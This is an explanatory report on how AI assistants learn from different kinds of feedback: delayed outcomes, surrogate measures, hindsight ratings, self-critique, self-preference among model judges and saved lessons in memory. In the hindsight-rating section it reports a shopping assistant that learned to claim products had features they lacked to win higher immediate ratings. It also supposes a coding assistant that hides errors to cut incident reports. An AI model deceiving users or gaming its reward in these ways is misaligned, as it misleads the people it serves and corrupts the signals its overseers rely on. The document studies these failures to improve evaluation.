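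The review by Gupta and Joshi mostly leaves out rewards learned from human preferences. It mentions one study of them, in which errors that depended on features of the output sometimes seriously impaired a method designed to withstand noise. That fits the pattern seen with automatic checkers. None of the experiments in this section used real people's reactions, which can also change during training as users become more trusting, lose patience or leave.

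The results also don't apply to systems that learn by writing notes to a memory. Random errors do limited harm in training because they mostly cancel out over thousands of small adjustments. An assistant that saves a lesson after a single wrong verdict has nothing to average it with, and the lesson can affect every later task that retrieves it.

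## Delayed outcomes: close to the real objective, hard to attribute

The customer who complained about the invoice dates noticed the wrong date because it mattered to them, and they didn't have to think of time zones to do so. In six weeks of use, the patch ran on every invoice the company issued, including those from the hour after midnight, which the tests had not covered.

This is the main argument for learning from delayed outcomes. The inputs are real, and the people who report a fault are often the ones it harms. The assistant's explanation of its patch, however convincing, did not affect the date the customer saw. But it is hard to learn from a complaint that arrives after six weeks, or from the absence of a complaint.

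### Failures that have not appeared yet

The patch had no recorded problems in the six weeks before the complaint, so a system that scored it then would have counted it as a success.

Suppose 10% of an assistant's patches eventually cause a failure, and the failures take 30 days on average to appear. If the delays are exponentially distributed (a hidden fault is equally likely to surface on any day), the share of failures visible by day $t$ is

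$$1 - e^{-t/30}.$$

28% of failures have appeared by day 10, 63% by day 30 and 95% by day 90, so a true failure rate of 10% appears to be 2.8% on day 10.

The error also favours newer versions. If a developer compares 60-day-old patches from one version with 10-day-old patches from the next, the observed failure rates will be 8.6% and 2.8%, even though the two versions are equally good.

Advertisers have the same problem, because a purchase can follow a click by up to a month. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, proposed fitting two models together. One predicts whether a customer will ever buy, and the other predicts how long the purchase will take. Applied to patches with exponential delays, let $p$ be the probability that a patch ever fails and $\lambda$ the daily rate at which hidden faults surface (here 1/30). A patch that failed after $d$ days contributes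 $p\,\lambda e^{-\lambda d}$ to the likelihood of the data, and a patch that has run for $e$ days without failing contributes

$$(1-p) + p\,e^{-\lambda e}.$$

The first term covers sound patches, and the second covers faulty ones that haven't failed yet. The developer picks the $p$ and $\lambda$ that make the whole record most likely, and both parameters can depend on features of the patch.

With the numbers above, a patch that has caused no trouble for 10 days has a 7.4% chance of being faulty, compared with 10% on the day of its release. The chance falls to 2.7% after six weeks and about 0.5% after 90 days. The method therefore counts ten days without trouble as weak evidence that the patch is sound, rather than as a success.

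The correction is only as accurate as the model of the delay. In the advertising data described in *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022), 58.7% of purchases came on the first day and the rest were spread evenly over a long period. An exponential curve fitted to that first day would predict that practically every purchase had happened by day 10. But if the later purchases were spread over a month, more than a quarter of all purchases would happen after day 10.

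*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) provides partial data on how long fixes to AI-written code take to arrive. Of the fixes that AI agents' merged pull requests received within 30 days, half arrived in the first week. The study doesn't cover later fixes, and the delays for some faults will not follow a smooth curve. For example, a bug in a year-end report will surface in January, no matter when the patch went live.

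A developer could avoid guessing by waiting until nearly all the outcomes are in, but the model would then learn from old data.

### Which change caused the outcome?

Suppose the team merges 40 other changes to its invoicing system in those six weeks, and complaints fall. The complaint rate doesn't show which change helped, or whether complaints fell only because customers were on holiday.

Such problems are common in published data on AI-written code. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) covers 3.52 million code changes at Google. Engineers reverted AI-generated C++ changes about 0.9 times as often as human-written ones. But the AI changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often, and reviewers raised 1.92 times as many objections that had to be resolved before submission. The revert rate includes only code that had passed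 these checks, so reviewers probably deserve some of the credit for the low rate.

Selection can produce much larger differences. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that changes handled by an automatic reviewer had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the production incident rate of other changes. However, the system is designed to approve only changes it scores as low-risk, so these changes would have caused few incidents even if the automatic review had added nothing.

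The results also vary by agent. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human commits, and OpenHands' commits 34% more often. People may use the two agents for different work, so the difference may not be due only to the quality of their code.

Later fixes are more direct evidence of whether the code was faulty. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, 4.5% of merged agent pull requests got a verified fix within 30 days. The odds of such a fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same repositories (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Comparing within repositories controls for differences between projects, but agents and people may still do different tasks in the same project.

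In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a study of 802 developers at a software company, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) checked for one such difference by comparing fixes with new features. A developer who is busy in a repository will open more of both, so only an excess of fixes over features suggests that the earlier code was faulty. The researchers found no significant excess in the two weeks after an AI-labelled change merged. They had no data on which files changed, so they call the result suggestive.

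Even the reason for a later change can be hard to establish. According to Rahman and colleagues, *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) found that later commits replaced AI-written lines about as often as human ones, but replaced them to correct faults at 1.49 times the human rate. When Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their own data, the result for corrections depended on how they classified the commits. In their earlier study, a search for the keyword "auth" had also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits. This made 29.7% of the changes to agent code look like preventive maintenance, compared with 18.8% for human code.

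Company-wide trends are even weaker evidence. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) reports that incidents per pull request more than tripled as companies adopted AI, while He and colleagues found that reverts stayed flat at their company. Faros also found a 31% rise in pull requests merged without review, which could explain some of the incidents.

The system's own actions can also change the outcome used to score it. Suppose an AI tool warns a doctor about a dangerous dose, the doctor lowers it, and the patient recovers. A scoring system that checks only whether harm followed will record the warning as a false alarm. A coding assistant can reduce incident reports by writing code that hides errors instead of fixing them.

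Randomised release solves much of this. The developer randomly assigns each customer to the old or the new version, so any other differences between the groups, including the season and how strict the customers are, are due to chance. The difference in their average outcomes then estimates the effect of the new version. If two changes ship together, the developer can randomise each one independently, which creates four groups and separates the effects. Randomisation would also show the benefit of the dosage warning, because patients whose doctors got warnings would do better on average than patients whose doctors didn't.

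It doesn't identify which patch caused a particular incident, and it requires that some people don't get the change. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. Developers' adoption of AI explained a roughly 1.5-fold increase, but the rest of the rise occurred among all developers at once in early 2026. It may have come from better models or from something unrelated, and comparing developers can't show which.

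Customers who share a project also share its bugs, so the developer has to randomise whole projects, which leaves fewer independent cases.

### Why rare failures teach slowly

Serious failures are, fortunately, rare, but this makes them slow to learn from. To detect a fall in the failure rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$ with 80% power at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

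cases. The table shows what this means for a version that prevents a quarter of failures.

| Fall in the failure rate | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% to 15% | 900 |
| 2% to 1.5% | 10,800 |
| 0.2% to 0.15% | 110,000 |

A team that merges 50 patches a week would need more than eight years to detect the fall from 2% to 1.5%. Delay makes this worse. If only 28% of failures are visible when the team compares the groups, it needs about 39,000 patches in each group instead of 10,800.

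A medical trial in Kenya shows the problem. It tested an AI tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and flags possible mistakes in diagnosis or treatment. ReachMD reports that 103 clinical officers at 16 primary care clinics were randomly assigned to work with the tool (52) or without it (51). According to epocrates, reviewers who didn't know which group they were judging found better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group. But among the 9,691 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it, and the difference was not significant.

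An earlier study of the tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), had a similar result. Across 39,849 visits, it found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but no significant difference in how patients said they were doing.

One explanation is that most patients in primary care recover even if their treatment isn't ideal, so better decisions make little difference within two weeks. Another is that the trial was too small. If the groups were equal in size and patients were independent, it had an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to about 1.3%, but could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Patients who see the same clinician aren't fully independent, and if their outcomes had a correlation of just 0.01, the 9,691 patients would provide about as much information as 5,000 independent ones.

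The trial's results are therefore consistent with both a tool that prevents a tenth of treatment failures and one that prevents none. A system that learned only from treatment failures would have had almost no useful feedback, even though the reviewers could see that the clinicians' work had improved.

### When the outcome is itself a proxy

The outcomes that companies record are often substitutes for what they care about. In customer service, for instance, companies often measure the share of tickets that an AI system resolves. Zendesk's *Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters* acknowledges that definitions of a resolution vary wildly across the market. Zendesk sells such systems and bases its prices on resolutions, so the definition also affects what its customers pay.

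Suppose 100 customers contact each of two support bots. The first bot solves 70 problems and passes 20 customers to a person, while 10 give up. The second solves 60 and passes 10 to a person, while 30 give up. If a ticket counts as resolved when the customer stops writing without reaching a person, the first bot scores 80% and the second scores 90%, even though the second solved fewer problems. Waiting longer won't correct this, because the customers who gave up may never write again.

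Reverts are a proxy too. Tran and colleagues found that functions written mostly by AI came to use more computing resources, despite the low revert rate. Over the year, their processor use rose to 1.31 times its starting level and their memory use to 1.36 times, while both rose to 1.25 times for mostly human-written functions. The study is observational, so some of the gap may come from what the functions were for. Still, an engineer is unlikely to revert a change because it uses slightly more memory, so a company that tracked only reverts would have missed the increase.

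### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

If the true outcome takes a year, a developer can try to predict it from what happens in the first weeks. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out a method for this. It needs two sets of data. The first is an experiment in which the developer knows who got the new version and what happened early on, but not the final outcome. The second is older data that contain both the early measures and the final outcome. The surrogate index is the average final outcome in the older data for people with given early measures $s$ and background characteristics $x$:

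$$\mu(s,x) = E[\,Y \mid S=s,\; X=x\,].$$

The developer calculates the index for everyone in the experiment and compares its average between the two groups.

For example, suppose that in the older data, the renewal rate after a year is 0.5 points higher for each additional percentage point of customers who return in the first week, and 2 points lower for each additional point who complain. If a new version raises the share who return by 2 points and the share who complain by 0.2 points, the predicted increase in the renewal rate is 0.5 × 2 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6 points.

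The crucial assumption, called surrogacy, is that the version affects the final outcome only through the early measures. Once you know a customer's early measures and background, knowing which version they had should tell you nothing more about whether they will renew:

$$W \perp Y \mid S, X,$$

where $W$ is the version. The relation between early and late outcomes also has to be the same in both sets of data, and the assignment to versions has to be free of hidden bias, which randomisation takes care of. Surrogacy is harder to defend, because neither set of data contains both the version and the final outcome. The data at hand therefore can't test it.

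Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California whose long-term results were already known. They hid the final outcomes at one site and used three others to learn how early employment related to later employment. Six quarters of data were enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the full results.

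Online platforms also have encouraging experience with early measures. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) pools the knowledge of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most of the experts thought that an effect rarely changes from good to bad over time. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The experts often found it hard to beat the simplest predictor, the early value of the same measure.

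The exceptions matter more for AI assistants. The experts said reversals are more common when a change affects the quality of content. Facebook, for example, weakened its filters against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. A chatbot that starts to flatter its users is probably closer to this case than to a typical Netflix experiment.

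Optimising the early measures can also break their connection to the final outcome. Customers who return within a week may renew more often because they found the product useful. In one expert's example, a team rewarded for weekly returns discovers that a notification every seven days brings people back. Returns and the predicted renewal rate both rise, but the product is no more useful. The prediction relies on older data, in which returning was a sign of usefulness, but customers may now be returning only because of the notification.

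The prediction can be too optimistic even without such tricks. People with a lot of free time may use a product more both now and next year, so the older data will exaggerate how much increasing current use raises later use. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this can produce a "surrogate paradox", in which a change increases early engagement but reduces long-term retention.

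A reinforcement learning algorithm searches for whatever raises its reward, so it is more likely than an ordinary product team to find something like the notifications. The Netflix result is little evidence about this risk, because training on an index changes the behaviour that the index was fitted to. The developer can keep some customers on the old version for a year and check whether the predicted gains appear. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, and even a few are valuable for checking a surrogate.

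### Rating advice after seeing its consequences

Another approach is to ask people for ratings only after they know how things turned out. When a user rates advice immediately, the rating depends partly on the user's guess about what will happen, and the advice can influence that guess. An assistant can therefore earn a high rating by making the user too optimistic.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with a shopping assistant. A customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to ask the assistant which of three products has it. The researchers trained small models on ratings from a larger model that played the customer. In one condition, the customer rated the assistant right after choosing a product. In the other, it first learned, through a simulation, whether the product met the requirement.

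With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the quality of the purchases fell. The assistant learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With ratings given in hindsight, satisfaction and quality rose together.

The researchers then had 200 people use the two trained assistants. They rated their assistant from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and decided whether to keep the purchase. Quality is scored as −1 for a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

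| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Quality of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

A developer looking at the first row would have had no reason to prefer either assistant. Among people who used the first assistant, immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with the quality of the decision.

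Simulated outcomes can help even if they are inaccurate. The simulation can run without access to the assistant's sales talk, so its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant said, and the assistant can't earn a better rating by exaggerating. A simulation can also produce the outcome in seconds, which avoids the delay.

The test conditions were favourable, though, because each purchase had a single cause and a clear result, and participants had been told what to want. The consequences of most advice are harder to simulate. Hindsight can also be incomplete, since a buyer who learns that the television has the right resolution may never find out that a cheaper one had it too.

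For the invoice patch, a hindsight rating would mean showing the user some exported invoices before asking whether the dates are right. As with the tests, this would expose the bug only if one of those invoices was issued just after midnight.

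## Self-critique: errors the model cannot see in its own work

The assistant reviewed its own patch in seconds, without help, and approved it. The customer's complaint about the invoices took six weeks to arrive. Self-critique is always available, so developers have a strong incentive to use it where they have no better feedback, but its usefulness depends mostly on why the work is wrong.

### Four procedures called self-correction

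The simplest procedure is rereading, in which a model looks for mistakes in its finished output and then revises it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), traces the standard version of this procedure to a 2023 method called Self-Refine. Rereading lets the model think more about the task but gives it no new information.

A model can also check its work with a tool, for example by running the patch on a sample invoice. This is an executable verifier because the result comes from a program. However, the model still chooses which invoice to try and interprets the result.

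Another procedure is to give the output to a fresh copy of the model. The copy isn't given the reasoning behind the output, so it can't be misled by that reasoning. But it has the same weights, so it shares any errors the model learned in training.

Finally, a different model can judge the output. It may have knowledge that the first model lacks, depending on how much their training differed.

Self-critique here means only that a model rereads its own work or a copy of the model judges it. Published results often combine self-critique with other procedures, so an agent that "corrects itself" with a test suite may succeed mostly because of the tests.

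### The argument from shared errors

The case against relying on self-critique rests on these premises:

1. Many errors come from a missing fact or a false belief, such as the belief that an invoice should carry the UTC date.
2. A critic with the same weights has the same gaps and the same false beliefs.
3. A critic approves work that agrees with its beliefs.

If all these conditions hold, the critic will approve most errors of this kind, so its approval will add little information when the model is wrong.

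The first premise covers only some errors. Others are slips, such as a dropped minus sign, which the model knows enough to catch on a second look. Suppose an assistant produces 100 outputs, of which 80 are correct, 10 contain a slip and 10 rest on a false belief. Its self-critique catches 80% of the slips and none of the false beliefs, and it wrongly rejects 5% of the correct outputs. The assistant then approves 76 correct outputs and 12 wrong ones, so about 86% of the approved outputs are correct, up from 80% before the review.

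Ten of the 12 remaining errors come from false beliefs. If the assistant reviews the approved work again with the same success rates, the share that is correct rises only to 87%, and the assistant discards another four good outputs.

If $s$ is the share of errors that come from shared beliefs, $c$ the share of slips that the critic catches and $a$ the share of good work it rejects, Youden's J is

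$$J = (1-s)\,c - a,$$

or 0.35 in this example. A more careful critic can raise $c$ and lower $a$, but J can't exceed $1-s$ unless the critic knows something that the author didn't.

Tayal and colleagues cite 2024 papers by Huang and colleagues and by Kamoi and colleagues as evidence that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the model that produced the work. They add that a critic can't supply a fact that the model never learned. Similarly, in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study of user complaints, a judge was 15.5 points less accurate on faults it couldn't repair on its own.

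### Is checking easier than producing?

One objection is that checking an answer may take less knowledge than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 works takes one multiplication. A model that often fails to find such an answer could still reliably recognise one.

This reply works when the critic knows what a correct answer requires. The assistant reviewing the invoice patch didn't know that the code had to use the date in Berlin. If it had known, it could probably have written the right code in the first place.

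Checking a solution can also be harder than producing one. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write programs to check other agents' work, using 222 tasks and 4,993 hidden test cases. It points out that a solver needs only one valid solution, while a checker has to accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. In selected failures, agents wrote checkers that enforced requirements the task didn't contain. The agents' own tests couldn't reveal the misunderstanding, because they either used only solutions that met the invented requirements or never confirmed that any valid solution would pass.

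A model can still catch some of its errors on a second look. In Lee's experiment, one model corrected many of its wrong answers after a challenge that contained no information, so it must already have had the knowledge to answer at least some of those questions correctly.

### The same mistake in someone else's text

A model can also fail to correct an error that it has the knowledge to correct. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. The mistakes ranged from "1 + 1 = 3" to faulty steps in longer mathematical solutions. Tsui then measured how often the model still reached the right answer, and defined the *blind spot* as

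$$1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{same error in the user's message})}.$$

A model that recovers from 60% of errors in the user's text but only 21% of the same errors in its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot across 14 models without extended reasoning was 64.5%.

The model corrects the same error when the user seems to have made it, so missing knowledge can't explain this gap. Tsui traces the gap to training data. In ordinary collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no words like "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction, because people prefer polished answers. In two large collections of reasoning examples, the typical answer contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

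Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and training one model on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced it by 76.0%. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot, so this weakness seems largely fixable.

But the 64.5% figure is for errors that Tsui inserted, most of which the models might never have made. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these, as the argument from shared errors predicts. Some of the misses may still have happened because the models didn't look carefully, so the experiment doesn't show how many came from a lack of knowledge.

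### What agents miss when they check with tools

Tools should help, because a program's output doesn't depend on the model's beliefs. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how much they help on 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. For each run, the researchers found the moment when the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt that state on a fresh machine, and ran the official tests, which the agent never saw. They could then compare the test results with what the agent concluded from its own checks.

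One task was to complete a formal proof that $n + m = m + n$. The agent wrote a proof that looked finished, but the proof checker immediately rejected it. The agent then found its slip, a step applied in the wrong direction, and the corrected proof passed.

The agents checked their work in 99.5% of runs, without any instruction to do so. The table shows the results for four of the ten agents and the average for all ten.

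| Agent | First solutions that were right | Wrong solutions caught | Solutions right after a clean check | Caught errors repaired | Final solutions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 62.8% | 75.7% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
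| Average of ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 51.5% | 49.4% | 57.3% |

When an agent's check found an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time, but solutions that passed the check were right only about half the time. The average J is respectable, at roughly 0.52, but most first solutions were wrong, so many of those that passed were wrong too.

The stronger agents caught a smaller share of their own errors than the weakest one. J is about 0.62 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.41 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 makes fewer errors, and those are probably harder to notice, so its lower J doesn't mean it is worse at checking. If better models mostly eliminate the easy mistakes, self-checks could become less informative even as the models' work improves.

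Checking was still worthwhile. Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 points between the first complete solution and the final one, although this gain reflects everything the agent did in between, not just checking. The figures also rely on other models to judge when a solution was complete and what the agent concluded. Those models agreed with human-checked labels on 77% to 87% of a small sample.

These agents could run programs and inspect files, which goes beyond self-critique, but they still missed almost four in ten wrong solutions. One likely reason is that an agent, like anyone who writes tests, has to think of the right thing to check.

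Luo and colleagues also found that models can learn to check their work better. They had a small model attempt a task and a stronger model take over to check and repair the attempt, then trained the small model on the stronger model's checks and repairs. This raised the success rates of three models by 9.7 to 16.9 points. The researchers kept only the examples that passed the official tests, so the improvement still depended on feedback from outside the models.

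### Do models favour their own work?

A model might also rate its own work too highly, which researchers call self-preference. Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that ranks its own answer first may have written the best one.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had models read a program and one of its tests, then predict whether the program would pass. For tests that the program actually failed, the researchers compared how often each model wrongly predicted a pass for its own code and for code by unrelated models. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own code as with unrelated models' code. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and slightly below 1 for two other models.

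GPT-5's ratio of 20 is high partly because it was a good judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A judge that wrongly passes only 0.5% of other models' failures reaches the same ratio by passing 10% of its own. Pombal and colleagues tested whether the ratio could be explained by GPT-5's failures being harder to spot than other models'. They grouped the programs by how often all the judges assessed them correctly. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and fell to zero in the easiest.

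If GPT-5 misunderstands how a piece of code behaves, it can write a bug and later overlook it for the same reason, even without favouring its own work.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a more direct control. They took questions on which a judge's own answer was worse than another model's and measured how often the judge preferred its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with an inferior answer from a third model and repeated the comparison. If the judge makes the same mistake when its own answer isn't there, the mistake can't be due to self-preference.

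On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference remained after the swap. On a set of mathematics problems, for example, Llama 3.1 70B preferred its own wrong answers 28.3% of the time, but preferred other models' wrong answers slightly more often. Some judges did favour their own answers. On a general knowledge test, Llama 3.3 70B preferred its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time, 23.3 points more than it preferred other models' wrong answers.

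These were mostly older models without extended reasoning, so the exact share may not apply to current ones. The result still fits the argument from shared errors. Who had written the answer mattered much less than whether the judges could answer the question themselves. Most of their mistakes came from questions they couldn't answer, and hiding the author's name wouldn't prevent those mistakes.

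Newer models sometimes show a clear preference for their own answers where there is no agreed right answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote them. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. All eight ranked their own answers higher, by between 0.32 places (Qwen3.8-27B) and 2.94 places (GPT-5.6 Sol).

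A small part of this is mechanical, because when the seven other judges each move their own answer up, they push the remaining answers down. If all eight judges favour themselves equally, each moves its own answer up by only 1.07 places, and the other judges' self-preference accounts for the rest.

Showing the judges who wrote each answer made the preference slightly weaker, so they don't seem to be deliberately promoting themselves. A simpler explanation is that a model writes what it considers a good answer and then judges by the same standard. For example, a model that values completeness will write long answers and rank them highly. The study has no completed physician review, so it can't show whether the models overrated their own answers or saw merits that the others missed. Scores were less consistent than ranks. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other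 judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale.

Other recent results vary by model and task. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on scientists' requests, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest of three judges but much less strict with itself. It favored its own work by 0.83 points, about twice the difference between the top two models. Grok 4.5 favored its own work by only 0.11 points.

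Several tests found no general bias towards a model's own work. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which compares judges' scores with a program's, GPT-5.4 didn't favour its own use of tools overall, although it overrated itself on calling them in the right order. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark on child safety, found no strong pattern of such bias among leading models.

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, offered four mid-tier models program-verified corrections to their own drafts. The models accepted the corrections 5.1 points less often than a fresh model did. The 95% confidence interval ran from 12.9 points less to 2.7 points more, so a moderate bias is still possible.

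Self-preference seems weakest where the criteria are simple and explicit. Pombal and colleagues found little of it on checkable instructions such as "use no commas", while GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100 on a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria. The programming result is the important exception, because a test's outcome is objective but can be difficult to predict.

### How much a different model adds

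Asking a different model avoids self-preference, but different models make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this with nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

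The correlation between two models' errors was 0.391 on average. By the formula used earlier for errors within a group of answers, the nine verdicts carry about as much information as

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

independent votes. At this correlation, even a very large panel can't exceed $1/0.391$, or about 2.6 votes. Five judges already provide about 1.96, so the last four add very little, and a hundred more judges with similar errors would add less than half a vote.

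All nine models were wrong together on 5.1% of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than 1 in 1,000 pairs. Their unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent errors. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for independent judges with the same individual error rates.

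Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. Still, the number of effective votes stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 on two other sets of language questions and on a task of choosing the better of two answers.

Kohli's panel contained different models, so it probably understates how strongly errors correlate among copies of one model. If the copies' errors had a correlation of 0.8, nine copies would be equivalent to only about 1.2 independent votes.

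Models also share tastes. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five older models chose between descriptions written by people and by AI. Every model preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human ones, between 77% and 95% of the time, while people preferred them 36% of the time. The models favoured their own text over other AI text by only 1.9 points, which is compatible with no self-preference. (Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and says the question bears on its business.) A second model with no self-preference might therefore still approve of the first model's writing for reasons readers don't share.

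A different model is still useful if it has information the first one lacks. When Pombal and colleagues combined five judges, the combined verdicts were at least as accurate and less biased. The improvement came mainly from including accurate judges, and less from using models from different developers.

### When a system saves its own verdicts

A mistaken self-critique does more damage if the system saves it as a lesson for later tasks.

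Reflexion, a method from 2023, has an agent write comments on its attempts and save them for the next try. Tayal and colleagues report that it solved 91% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Each task describes what the program should do, so the model already has the main requirement, and many of the errors left to catch are likely to be slips. ExpeL, a later method, extracts general rules by comparing successful and failed attempts. If the model itself decides which attempts succeeded, a wrong judgment can reverse a rule, and the agent then learns to avoid what worked.

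Luo and colleagues' figures suggest that if an agent saved the lesson "this method works" whenever its check of a first solution found no error, about half of these lessons would describe solutions that failed. If it instead saved "this method failed" whenever a check found an error, more than 90% of the lessons would be right about the failure. They might still give the wrong reason for it, since the agents in the study repaired only about half of the errors they caught.

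False lessons can also build up. Suppose an agent saves 10 lessons a week, 2 of them false, and a weekly review removes each false lesson with probability $d$. The number of false lessons in memory eventually levels off at

$$\frac{2}{d}.$$

That is 4 false lessons if the review catches half of them each week and 20 if it catches a tenth. If the review catches none, the number grows without limit. Lower values of $d$ are more realistic when the same model does the reviewing, because it has already approved every false lesson in memory.

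Tayal and colleagues warn that poor memories pass on mistakes, but they don't report how often. Experiments by Mao and colleagues with false claims from users suggest that editing a stored note afterwards does little to undo the damage.

A stored lesson can also weaken an otherwise independent critic. Suppose the assistant approves its invoice patch and saves the note "invoice dates must be in UTC; checked and correct". A different model might have questioned the time zone, but if it reads the note before reviewing the next patch, it is more likely to make the same mistake, and its agreement will look like independent confirmation.

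The problem is older than language models. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that wrote, tested and revised its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand.

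## What to do with each kind of feedback by default

A deployed assistant has to respond to feedback before anyone has measured how often that feedback is wrong. The table gives a default response to each kind of feedback. A developer who has measured how often a kind of feedback is wrong on their own product should rely on those measurements instead.

| Feedback | What it is evidence of | Main failure | What it may change on its own | What would justify a wider change | When to review it |
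|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit correction | What this person wants or believes | The person is mistaken, or the wish has narrower limits than the words | The current output, and later work for that user or project | Proof that the task requires it, or a survey showing that enough users want it | When the user contradicts it, or the thing it refers to changes |
| Implicit acceptance | The user was content enough to keep the work | The user missed the fault | Nothing after one case; in large numbers, the choice between two versions | An audit of both kept and rejected work | When the product or its users change |
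| Executable verifier | The work has the checked property on the tested inputs | The tests leave out an input or a requirement | A failure can block a release; a pass sends the work to the next check | New tests that the model hasn't seen | When a fault gets past the tests, or the requirements change |
| Delayed outcome | What happened in real use | Something else caused it, or the failures haven't appeared yet | It reopens earlier conclusions and suspends lessons that depend on them | A reproduced fault or a randomised comparison | Once most failures have had time to appear |
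| Self-critique | The model's own doubts | The critic has the same false beliefs as the author | The list of things to check | The result of such a check | As soon as that result arrives |

### The reasons for each default

A correction takes effect immediately because the user often knows something the assistant doesn't. It applies only to that user or project because people rarely state the limits of what they ask for. Experiments support both rules. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests, corrections helped models repair their answers. In the SLIFT experiments, turning optional requests into defaults for everyone worked about as well as ignoring the requests.

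*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a bolder approach, in which every accepted code review comment becomes a lasting rule for the coding agent. This makes sense for a comment such as "close the database connection", which any competent reviewer would make, but a comment about variable names may only reflect one reviewer's taste.

Companies also disagree about acceptance. In an example from Microsoft's training course *Build active learning from human feedback*, a manager approves an agent's proposed exception to a returns policy, and the course concludes that the proposal was correct. A manager who examines an unusual case probably deserves more trust than a user who keeps a draft, but managers can miss things too.

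Cursor is more careful with Bugbot, its code review tool. Bugbot turns developers' reactions into candidate rules, tests them against new pull requests, and activates a rule only as evidence accumulates. It can also disable a rule that starts to get consistently negative reactions.

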